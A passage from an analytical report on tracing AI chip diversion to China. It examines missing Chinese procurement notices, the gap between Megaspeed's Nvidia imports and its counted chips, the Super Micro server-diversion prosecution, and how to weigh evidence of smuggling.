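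Article 14 covers foreign governments' restrictions on China and those who help carry them out. It allows China to put organisations and individuals on a countermeasures list. Zhong Lun notes that China had already taken such measures in 2023 against an American data firm accused of collecting sensitive information about Xinjiang. A second set of regulations, issued six days later, adds to China's powers to retaliate against companies that implement foreign sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026).

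The Commerce Ministry followed in June with 22-article rules on supply-chain investigations. The rules set out how the ministry conducts its own inquiries (Xinhua, *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations*, 2026) and do not create a permit system for foreign researchers.

### The risk to investigators and their sources

Chinese authorities punished private investigators before the 2026 rules. In March 2023, they closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five local employees, according to CNN (2023). The city's statistics bureau then accused Mintz of conducting 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan and fined the firm the same amount, about $1.5 million in total, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

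All 37 investigations ended before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect, so the authorities could penalise ordinary commercial research under older rules on surveys. Michigan Public (2025) reports that it is still unclear what statistics were involved. The five employees were free by March 2025, two years after the raid, and Mintz has closed its Beijing and Hong Kong operations. The authorities also raided the consultancies Bain and Capvision in 2023, according to The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison*.

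Using only public data does not reliably protect researchers from detention in China. China has held the American seismologist Youlin Chen since November 2024 and charged him with espionage. His wife and US officials say investigators questioned him repeatedly about research on North Korean nuclear tests that used publicly available data, according to The Pioneer's *China detains US Seismologist on espionage charges over nuclear test research* (2026). China says it is handling the case according to law. The case does not involve chips, and the evidence against Chen is not public, but anyone planning to visit China after publishing on military tenders has reason to consider it.

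Sources inside China face the greater danger. In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security publicised the case of a scientist who had revealed details of research projects as a paid consultant for a foreign firm. He escaped punishment because he reported himself, according to Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026). An analyst who pays a Chinese engineer to describe a data centre's hardware could put the engineer in a similar position.

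This caution also makes published findings harder to check. Probasco and colleagues leave out citations to individual military documents, partly because the documents are sensitive, and invite readers to contact them. C4ADS also provides its contracts only on request. Both choices are reasonable, but most readers have to rely on documents they haven't seen.

### Fewer notices or fewer purchases?

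The number of notices an analyst finds depends on four things:

notices found = purchases × share published × share still reachable × share naming the chip

In a hypothetical example, Chinese public bodies buy 50% more controlled chips in 2026 than in 2024, but an analyst finds a third fewer procurement notices.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 200 | 300 |
| Share with a published notice | 50% | 40% |
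| Share of those still reachable | 90% | 60% |
| Share of those naming the chip | 60% | 50% |
| Notices found | 54 | 36 |

Missing notices can also make procurement appear to grow when it has fallen. MERICS checked 3,863 links to official documents from 2021 and found that only 78% still worked in July 2023. Most of the rest had vanished because of website changes or failures, and working sites had removed only about 2%. If an analyst searching today finds 78 notices from two years ago and 90 from this year, the number appears to have grown by 15%. But if notices disappear as fast as those links did, there were originally about 100 older ones, and the number has fallen by 10%. A fair comparison would use notices collected the same length of time after publication.

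Many tenders carry project numbers, which can help analysts tell a fall in publication from a fall in buying. MERICS used gaps in the serial numbers of State Council documents in a similar way, estimating that the share made public fell from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022. With tenders, a university might number 120 in 2024, of which an analyst finds 108, including 12 for controlled chips. In 2026 it might number 125, of which the analyst finds only 75, including 8 for controlled chips. Chips account for about 11% of the tenders found in both years, so the missing tenders would explain the fall from 12 to 8 without any change in buying.

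This test fails if the university withholds only its chip tenders or publishes them without the model number. A rise in tenders for single servers priced at over 2 million yuan with no chip named would suggest that buyers were hiding model numbers more often.

Timing and geography can also help distinguish a block from a real drop in notices. A block usually affects everything on a site at once, so notices for microscopes and office furniture should disappear on the same day as those for H100s. If chip notices drop in Anhui but not in neighbouring provinces, the analyst should check whether the Anhui sites are blocked before attributing the drop to lower demand. The most direct test is to repeat the search through a connection inside China, as Brussee did from Shanghai using a commercial network of home internet connections. Asking a friend in Beijing to run the search would shift the legal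 risk to the friend.

### Saved copies, data sellers and foreign records

Researchers increasingly depend on copies made before a record disappeared. Public web archives hold some of these copies, and Brussee used one such archive to work out when Anhui's block began. But an archive that collects pages from outside China is blocked like any other foreign visitor, so its coverage is worst for the blocked sites, where analysts most need it. It is safer to save each notice, with its attachments and web address, on the day it appears.

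Commercial data sellers can fill some gaps. C4ADS, for example, used WireScreen's company data to trace the owners of one chip supplier. But if a seller's collection grows each year, its data can show a rising trend even when the underlying activity hasn't changed. Two studies that use the same seller's data don't independently confirm each other. An analyst should ask when the seller began collecting from each website and whether it keeps notices that have since gone offline.

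Chinese censors cannot restrict foreign shipment records, company registers and court files, but these seldom name the university or military unit that ends up with the chips. Foreign sources are therefore a poor substitute for a closed Chinese tender site.

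## Worked example: Megaspeed's imports and installed chips

Foreign records can still give a detailed picture of an importer outside China. The most closely studied such importer is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres. It became South-East Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware within three years of its launch in 2023. Reporters compared its imports with Nvidia's counts and could not account for tens of thousands of chips. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them reached China.

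### From a Chinese gaming firm to a Singapore shell company

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Megaspeed split from 7Road five months after the US chip controls of October 2022. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, lists Megaspeed's owners after the split.

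| Period | Owner on paper |
|---|---|
| Until early 2023 | 7Road |
| Early 2023 to November 2023 | Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le |
| From November 2023 | A Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean |

Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. Four days after the sale to Tan's company, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. The sale and the partnership may have been connected, since a Singaporean owner would have made the company easier to approve.

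Tan was hard to find. The New York Times followed the shell company's address to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. A week later, Cheong and Lim (2025), in *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, traced another of his addresses, for Monster Investment, to a co-working space that had no record of the company. Megaspeed's human resources manager said that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited Singapore, which is more telling than either address.

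The best evidence about who controlled Megaspeed comes from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as the company's former chief executive, chair and "one of the key controllers". Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. The registered owner was therefore not the only person in charge, though the evidence doesn't establish whether Huang was acting for anyone else.

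C4ADS also examined the ownership and cautiously concluded that the ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. This conclusion does not independently confirm the newspaper's findings, because C4ADS had supplied some of the analysis for them.

If Megaspeed was still Chinese in practice, its purchases needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia said its compliance team had found that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Even without Chinese shareholders, someone in China could have controlled the company through another arrangement.

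The source of the money for Megaspeed's imports might help settle whether its split from 7Road was genuine. Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and its later imports were worth about 800 times as much. Neither the New York Times nor Bloomberg could establish who paid. A bank loan or advance payments from customers would be ordinary explanations, but money from 7Road or its shareholders would be much harder to reconcile with a genuine split.

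### What the import records contain

In early 2024, Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. The New York Times obtained Malaysian records through the data seller ImportGenius. They list more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, together worth nearly $2 billion. The average shipment was worth almost $10 million, nearly 40 times the average in the C4ADS study of fifty shipments.

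The newspaper published one of these records in full. On 27 June 2024, Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million of servers containing H800 chips, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The seller was Aivres, the Californian server maker with a blacklisted Chinese parent. Aivres supplied most of Speedmatrix's chips.

The record's HS code begins with 8471.80, so a search for only 8471.50, the code Nvidia uses for AI servers, would have missed it. The flight left Los Angeles, but American air cargo records are closed, so the shipment was visible only in Malaysian records. The published fields don't give the number of servers, but at $300,000 each, there would have been about 85, with 680 chips.

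The choice of the H800 is odd because Nvidia designed it for China, and a Malaysian company could have bought the faster H100 without a licence. Aivres may have had H800s left over after the October 2023 rule blocked their sale to China.

Reporters who went to the address in the record found a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Speedmatrix also had an office in a shopping mall in Johor, where an administrator said it was "not clear" what the company did. Neither place could have held the servers. Megaspeed rented space in other companies' data centres, so its offices are weak evidence about its computing.

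Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation found a much larger total. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, another data seller. They work out to about $33,800 per GPU, a plausible average for a mix of older chips and Blackwells.

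Other totals in circulation measure different things.

| Total | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Restricted Nvidia technology shipped to Speedmatrix | June 2024 to June 2025 |
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 |
| More than $4.8 billion | Reported purchases | About two years |
| $13.3 billion | Recorded contracts for Nvidia hardware | Not stated |

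The third figure comes from Evertiq. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) combines it with Bloomberg's figure to give a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023. C4ADS dates the $4.6 billion from 2022, before Megaspeed existed under that name, but the date is probably imprecise.

The difference between the first two totals is harder to explain. A late batch in November 2025, described below, accounts for about $0.8 billion of it, and shipments to Indonesia and to other Megaspeed companies could account for more. But the two datasets also seem to differ on timing. The New York Times found that Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of chips in three months from the summer of 2024 and roughly another $1 billion over the next nine months. Cryptopolitan says most of the purchases came in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US licensing rule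 for South-East Asia was due to take effect. If "most" is measured by value, Megaspeed spent over $2.3 billion in those six weeks, more than twice what the Times found for the nine months.

Someone with access to both datasets could match the bill of lading numbers to find which shipments each one lacks. Until then, $4.6 billion is the better estimate because of its wider coverage, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat any data seller's total as exact.

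The $13.3 billion figure, which Reuters reported and International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026) repeated, is the value of contracts, so it should not be compared with Nvidia's chip counts. Some of the orders may never have shipped, especially after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and contracts between related companies can include the same servers twice.

### 136,000 imported and 86,000 counted

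Nvidia gave US officials a count of Megaspeed's chips that turned out to be 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, an account of a Bloomberg report from November 2026. If Bloomberg was comparing the count with the import total it had published a year earlier, the calculation is:

136,000 − 50,000 = 86,000 chips counted

50,000 ÷ 136,000 = 37% of imports missing from the count

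Stanciuc describes the 86,000 as chips sold to Megaspeed through Nvidia's hardware partners. A list of sales doesn't establish where the chips are, so the figure may not match the number installed in Megaspeed's data centres.

Nvidia's site visits offer a way to check. Inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials list only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in the data centres its teams visited, although Blackwells made up more than half of the imports. The accounts of Bloomberg's work don't make it entirely clear whether that share is by number of chips or by value. The table shows both cases, using the minimum share of one half. Both assume that "a few thousand" means 5,000, that a Blackwell cost $45,000 and that every older chip was in place.

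| | Half of the chips were Blackwells | Half of the money went on Blackwells |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells imported | 68,000 | 51,000 |
| Older chips imported | 68,000 | 85,000 |
| Most that could have been in the data centres | 73,000 | 90,000 |
| Blackwells not seen there | 63,000 | 46,000 |

If half of the chips were Blackwells, the data centres can't have held 86,000 GPUs, so the count must have included chips in storage or chips that Nvidia knew about only from sales records. If half of the money went on Blackwells, 86,000 installed chips is possible, and nearly all of the missing chips would be Blackwells. The first reading fits Thairath Online's wording better.

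The 50,000-chip gap between imports and installed chips is probably the same as the 50,000-chip shortfall in the count for US officials, since both seem to compare the same customs records with information that Nvidia gave Washington. Adding them together to get 100,000 missing chips would probably count the same chips twice.

If Nvidia inspected the sites and could not find 50,000 chips, Megaspeed had to explain where they were. But if the chips were missing from Nvidia's list of sales, its inspectors may not have known to look for them. In November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". Nvidia could have confirmed this for every chip on its list even if the list was incomplete.

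### Where the other chips could have been

In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that the missing hardware was in storage, that it had checked the additional warehouses holding it, and that none of it had gone to China. By then, Nvidia had identified "substantially" all of the products sent to Megaspeed and planned to visit again. It declined to say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing.

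The chips could plausibly have been stored for a while. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 chips need about 100 megawatts, and the load from all of Malaysia's data centres grew by only about twice that in the first half of 2025. A company that rushed to buy chips before a May deadline could easily have had to wait for data halls to be finished. The chips would take up little room in storage, since 50,000 of them fit in 6,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 800 tonnes in total.

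But most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months by December. Rented out at $1.50 per chip per hour, roughly what a Chinese university paid to rent H200s, 50,000 chips would earn about $54 million a month. A company with no obvious source of money would have had a strong reason to switch them on or sell them.

Chips in transit explain much less of the gap, because a flight takes a day or two and customs clearance usually takes days. The import total runs to November 2025 and includes 17,544 chips known to have arrived that month, but Nvidia may have compiled its count earlier. If its count left those chips out, the unexplained gap falls to about 32,500, or 24% of imports.

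Bloomberg's import total could also count some chips twice, because it combines records from two countries. A server that entered Malaysia and then moved to an Indonesian data centre could appear in both. Subtracting shipments that Megaspeed companies sent between the two countries would remove these duplicates. But duplicates would have to make up more than a third of the recorded chips to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

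Misreading shipment descriptions could make the chip count too high or too low. The H800 record describes its contents partly as "modules", and one module can hold eight chips, so an analyst who misread such entries could be wrong by a factor of eight for that shipment. The average price limits how large such errors could be. If the true number of GPUs were 86,000, the $4.6 billion would imply about $53,500 each, which is too high if a large share were H800s and H100s.

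Megaspeed might have sold some of the chips to another company in South-East Asia. Such a sale would generally have been lawful if the buyer was not Chinese-owned, and Nvidia would not have found those chips at Megaspeed's sites. An affiliate could also have held them. Malaysia's trade ministry may have permit records for any sales after July 2025, but most of the imports came before that. Neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed has publicly offered resale as an explanation.

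Diversion to China would also produce the gap, and there are several reasons to take that possibility seriously. When an American export-control official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor in September 2024, Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. Officials were concerned because some companies show equipment to inspectors and later ship it elsewhere. But an inspector would also find boxed equipment at a site that was still being fitted out.

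Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. This is a more serious problem with Nvidia's account of the sites. It doesn't prove that the visits didn't happen, because an operator might not know the name of a customer that rents through another tenant. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

Bloomberg also found a hint of a site in China. In 2024, Megaspeed circulated a Mandarin investor presentation that said the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner was in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding, which claimed to have staff in South-East Asia, had advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai that involved working on restricted Nvidia GPUs. Companies exaggerate in investor presentations, and a job advertisement doesn't establish that the chips exist.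 Still, these documents deserve more weight than the empty offices, because they concern chips in China and not just an unusual company.

Customs totals are consistent with diversion but don't confirm it. At the average import price, 50,000 chips would be worth about $1.7 billion, which is less than the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade. Nobody has published a shipment record that connects the chips to that gap.

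Storage and timing together could explain the whole gap only if the warehouses held more than 30,000 chips. Nvidia could largely settle the question by publishing the number of chips it found there.

Even if every chip were accounted for, that would not show that the chips were serving South-East Asia. Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the human resources manager said most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. Such remote access was generally lawful at the time. The chips that Nvidia found may therefore have added far more to Chinese companies' computing power than any that went missing, but they don't count as diverted unless Megaspeed itself was Chinese.

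### 17,544 chips after the sales ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Stanciuc reports that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. This is probably the batch that Bloomberg mentioned in December 2025 without giving a number, in which case the 136,000 already includes it.

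The price is about $45,000 per chip. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed, but these can't explain the batch. In racks of 72, the chips would fill about 244 racks and need about 32 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is enough for a sizeable new data centre.

A server maker or distributor could have bought the GB300s before June and delivered them five months later, or bought them afterwards while naming a different customer. The ban would have failed either way, but the second case would be more serious because someone would have misled Nvidia or ignored its instructions. The seller's name in the import records and the date of Nvidia's sale to that company would help distinguish the two. Megaspeed could also have already owned the chips and been moving them into Malaysia from another country.

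The delivery may have been legal. Nvidia's ban was its own decision, and a Malaysian company without Chinese owners still needed no US licence for a GB300 in November 2025. That month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no.

The ban also changes the interpretation of earlier evidence. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that shipments of advanced chips to Megaspeed had stopped by late July. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but didn't explain why. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, but a reader who didn't know this could have concluded that Megaspeed had run out of money or been frightened off by investigators. The November batch later showed that the stop was temporary.

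A serial number might connect a chip of this type to China. The loan documents from Shanghai described in an earlier section use one to identify a GB300 rack at a data centre that The Business Times' headline ties to Alice Huang. If that number matched a machine in the Malaysian shipments, it would be the first public evidence of diversion from Megaspeed. Without a match, the shared executive and chip model are a good lead, but the rack could have come from another importer.

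### The investigations and the Entity List

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. American agents inspected Megaspeed in June and interviewed Huang, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments issued the statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, but did not identify the errors or comment on the number of missing chips.

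Singapore's account differs from the American one on when Singapore learned of US interest in Megaspeed. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of this interest on 24 June 2025, the day of the inspection. Three people told the New York Times that US officials had raised their concerns with Singapore and Malaysia after the visit to Johor in September 2024. The Americans may have spoken to a different Singapore agency, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

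Singapore's own investigation began in February 2025 and concerns possible false declarations about servers that companies exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere. They asked for American help in getting information from Super Micro but say they have received little. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

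On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), they now need a licence for everything covered by US export regulations, and officials will presume against granting one. The other six include Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Searches of shipment records for Megaspeed should include these names too, since a total based only on the parent's name could leave out a large share of the imports.

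The department cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but did not say that diversion took place. A listing has to meet a lower standard than a conviction, so the decision shows that officials were worried but adds no public evidence about where the chips are.

The listing also came late. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four government departments had wanted it for months. Megaspeed was under investigation throughout the two years before the listing, but an investigator who checked the Entity List during that time would not have found the company there. The listing does not make those earlier purchases unlawful.

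The US blacklisting may have little effect on Megaspeed's access to new chips. Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company, and most advanced chips for Malaysia and Singapore have needed a licence since 19 November. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) points to a possible gap for weaker products. The blacklisting may affect Megaspeed's existing servers sooner, because listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates.

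No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The joint statement a few days later announced none, and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". It also mentions 17 defendants in six other smuggling investigations. Neither these defendants nor the four people and four companies that Singapore has charged in server cases since February 2025 should be confused with Megaspeed or its staff.

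Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. In November 2026, it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census will need serial numbers to be convincing. It will also have to track equipment as it is moved, because Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant.

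## Judging the evidence and estimating what it misses

Megaspeed's missing chips are better documented than most claims of diversion, but nobody has shown where they went. The evidence for other claims ranges from an advertisement to a guilty plea, and journalists tend to call all of these cases smuggling. Anyone adding up the claims needs to sort them first by how much investigators have established.

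### From an anomaly to a court finding

| Stage | What investigators know | Example | What would take the claim further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Figures that should agree don't | The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese server records | Ruling out lawful explanations; records that name companies |
| Suspect company | A named buyer can't account for its chips | Megaspeed | A record of chips leaving, or a serial number that turns up in China |
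| Named shipment | Sender, receiver, date and controlled chip | The A100s that Etron Vietnam sent to Hong Kong | A second source for the contents; proof of arrival |
| Confirmed end user | Who has the chips | The Hong Kong lecturer who described buying four A100s | The import date and the exporter's name |
| Court finding | A defendant has admitted an unlawful export, or a court has found one | Hao Global's guilty plea | Facts outside the plea, such as the final customer |

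Claims don't have to pass through these stages in order. A university's contract may identify the end user but not the exporter, and a guilty plea can establish that the export happened without naming the Chinese customer. An indictment ranks just below a court finding because a grand jury has found enough evidence for charges, but the defence hasn't yet challenged that evidence at trial.

A claim usually gets stronger because someone finds a different kind of record. A single serial number could identify the sender, while another year of customs totals might only widen the Malaysian gap. A claim can also fail at any stage before a court finding, for example if the exporter turns out to have had a licence.

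### How much a warning sign is worth

As with the signs of a front company, even a good test produces mostly false alarms when diverters are rare. If 20 of 1,000 importers divert servers, a test that flags 80% of the diverters and 10% of the other importers will flag 16 diverters and 98 honest companies, so only 14% of the flagged companies are diverters.

The same calculation is easier to extend in odds:

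odds after the test = odds before × (share of diverters flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

Before testing, the odds that a company is a diverter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The test flags 80% of diverters and 10% of other companies, so failing it multiplies the odds by 8, making them 8 to 49, a probability of 14%. Failing a second independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 8 again, making them 64 to 49, or 57%. About 23 companies fail both tests, and 13 of them are diverters. Requiring a company to fail both tests misses 7 of the 20 diverters, up from 4 with one test.

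The result depends as much on the starting share, which nobody knows. If only 2 of the 1,000 companies were diverters, a company that failed both tests would have only an 11% chance of being one. An investigator can at least estimate how accurate a test is by trying it on buyers from court cases and on a sample of well-established cloud companies.

The second test helps only if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. If two data sellers copy the same customs file, a clerk's error will appear in both products, so agreement between them leaves the probability at 14%. The New York Times and Bloomberg used different data sellers to study Megaspeed. Using different sellers protects against a mistake by one of them, but not against a false declaration to Malaysian customs.

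News reports can multiply in the same way. When Bloomberg named the alleged intermediary in the Super Micro case in May 2026, Reuters (2026) relayed the story the same day and said it could not immediately verify the report. A reader who found both articles would still have only Bloomberg's unnamed sources. One way to check whether two sources are independent is to look for a single mistake that could make both wrong. It is hard to think of one for a customs declaration and a manufacturer's list of serial numbers.

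### $2.5 billion bought, $510 million traced to China

The biggest American prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, accuses the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang and the broker Willy Sun of having a South-East Asian firm, which prosecutors call "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from American factories to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

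The $2.5 billion that press accounts usually give as the size of the scheme is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. The only amount the department explicitly says went to China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, also alleges that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went there. If "most" refers to value, the alleged diversion was worth more than $1.25 billion.

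Even the official descriptions differ. In the department's release, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers". *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead. At $300,000 each, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers. The total would be in the hundreds only if the servers cost more than half a million dollars each on average. The 2,107 alleged dummies also suggest a larger number, but that figure comes from the same indictment, so it isn't independent support.

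Each defendant is at a different point in the legal process:

| Defendant | Status |
|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026; sentencing on 8 September 2027 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Chang | At large in Taiwan, according to prosecutors |

The Justice Department's March release lists three charges against each man: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. It notes that defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty. Sun's plea also covers a conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea. That date may be a mistake or the date of a later filing.

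Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* gave 2 November 2026 as the original date of Liaw's trial. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the court postponed it to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that could produce documents useful to the defence. The May date is presumably a further delay.

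Sun's guilty plea puts the existence of the scheme at the top of the scale of evidence, but doesn't establish Liaw's part in it. A defendant who hopes for a shorter sentence also has a reason to say what prosecutors want to hear, and Liaw's lawyers will no doubt point that out if Sun testifies.

The identities of the Chinese customers are much less certain. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed people who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and Alibaba as one of several end customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. The same article says Chang had pleaded not guilty, but *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to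 China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang has never appeared in court. The Bloomberg report's error about the plea doesn't discredit its main claim, but it shows that even careful reports contain mistakes.

### Who noticed first

Super Micro's own compliance team seems to have noticed the problem before anyone outside the company. Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter to June 2024, and this rapid growth led the team to audit Company-1 and pause shipments that October. The team briefly paused them again in April 2025. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space.

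Several days after another audit in August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked Super Micro to stop all shipments to Company-1. It is unclear what prompted the request. The public heard about the scheme only in March 2026.

Bloomberg later compared this timeline with commercial import records for OBON. OBON's imports under the code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, climbed in April and May 2025 and then slowed again. Customs records and a company's compliance files come from different sources, so the match does support the claim that OBON is Company-1. But many importers were rushing to buy servers that spring before an expected US licensing rule, and the reporters already knew which months to look at. A fairer test would be to count how many other importers in the region show the same pattern.

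An outsider trying to spot the scheme earlier might have done better to check electricity demand than the shape of the import curve. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, which would need around 160 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each. OBON had announced one small data centre in Bangkok. An analyst with the import records in mid-2025 could have asked where the rest of the servers were, which the false leases were allegedly meant to account for. Even so, the servers might have been in a warehouse, so the gap alone would not have proved diversion.

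| Case | How it started | What open records added |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Company audits from 2024, then a government hold | Import records that fit the timeline, after the charges |
| Megaspeed | Commerce Department investigation in 2024 | Import totals and ownership, before any charges |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Agents detained a shipment in February 2025; a tip followed | Apparently nothing |
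| Server orders through Thailand | A seller's compliance checks stopped a purchase in 2023 | Apparently nothing |

Officials or sellers were ahead of outside analysts in all four cases. Prosecutors can also obtain messages, bank records and warehouse video that no outsider will see. But their cases are slow, and they cover only some of the people involved because they need a defendant whom a court can reach. A Chinese university that bought eight smuggled chips will probably never appear in an American indictment except as a customer, but it may well appear in a search of procurement records. Open-source work therefore covers buyers better than prosecutions do, but covers sellers less well, and there is little overlap that would let one confirm the other.

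The $510 million in the Super Micro case is also about 38 times the total value of the shipments that C4ADS found by keyword search.

Official detection is also limited. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement restrict its investigations inside China. They also say that open-source researchers were better able to trace Western chips to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian weapons that contained them. Nobody in China has a similar reason to open a server and report which chips it contains.

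### What Nvidia denied

Jensen Huang's 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion was wrong even before the major US indictments. Newspapers had published interviews with sellers in 2024, and Singapore had charged three men by March 2025. If Huang meant evidence that a court had accepted, his claim could have been true until October 2025 at the latest, when Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty.

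The CyberScoop opinion piece *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* contrasts this remark, and Huang's dismissal of other reports as "tall tales", with the charges prosecutors brought against six men within three weeks in 2026. Three were the Super Micro defendants, and the other three were accused of using false buyers in Thailand. The contrast is fair, though charges alone don't prove diversion.

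Nvidia may well have believed what it said. Its customer in the Super Micro case was a well-known American company, whose own auditors had allegedly counted dummy servers. But Nvidia couldn't conclude that there was no diversion just because it hadn't seen any. Super Micro's early statements had a similar problem. In May 2026, before the company's internal investigation had finished, its chief executive said nobody there was involved apart from those named in the indictment. By August, Fortune (2026) reports, the investigation had led to dismissals in sales, technical support and business development for breaches of company policy, though these breaches don't necessarily mean that the employees took part in the scheme.

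### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, a figure that tries to include smuggling nobody has noticed, which a count of public allegations would miss. Epoch blended two separate estimates, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and one based on sales inside China. It ran each as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with different random values for the uncertain inputs.

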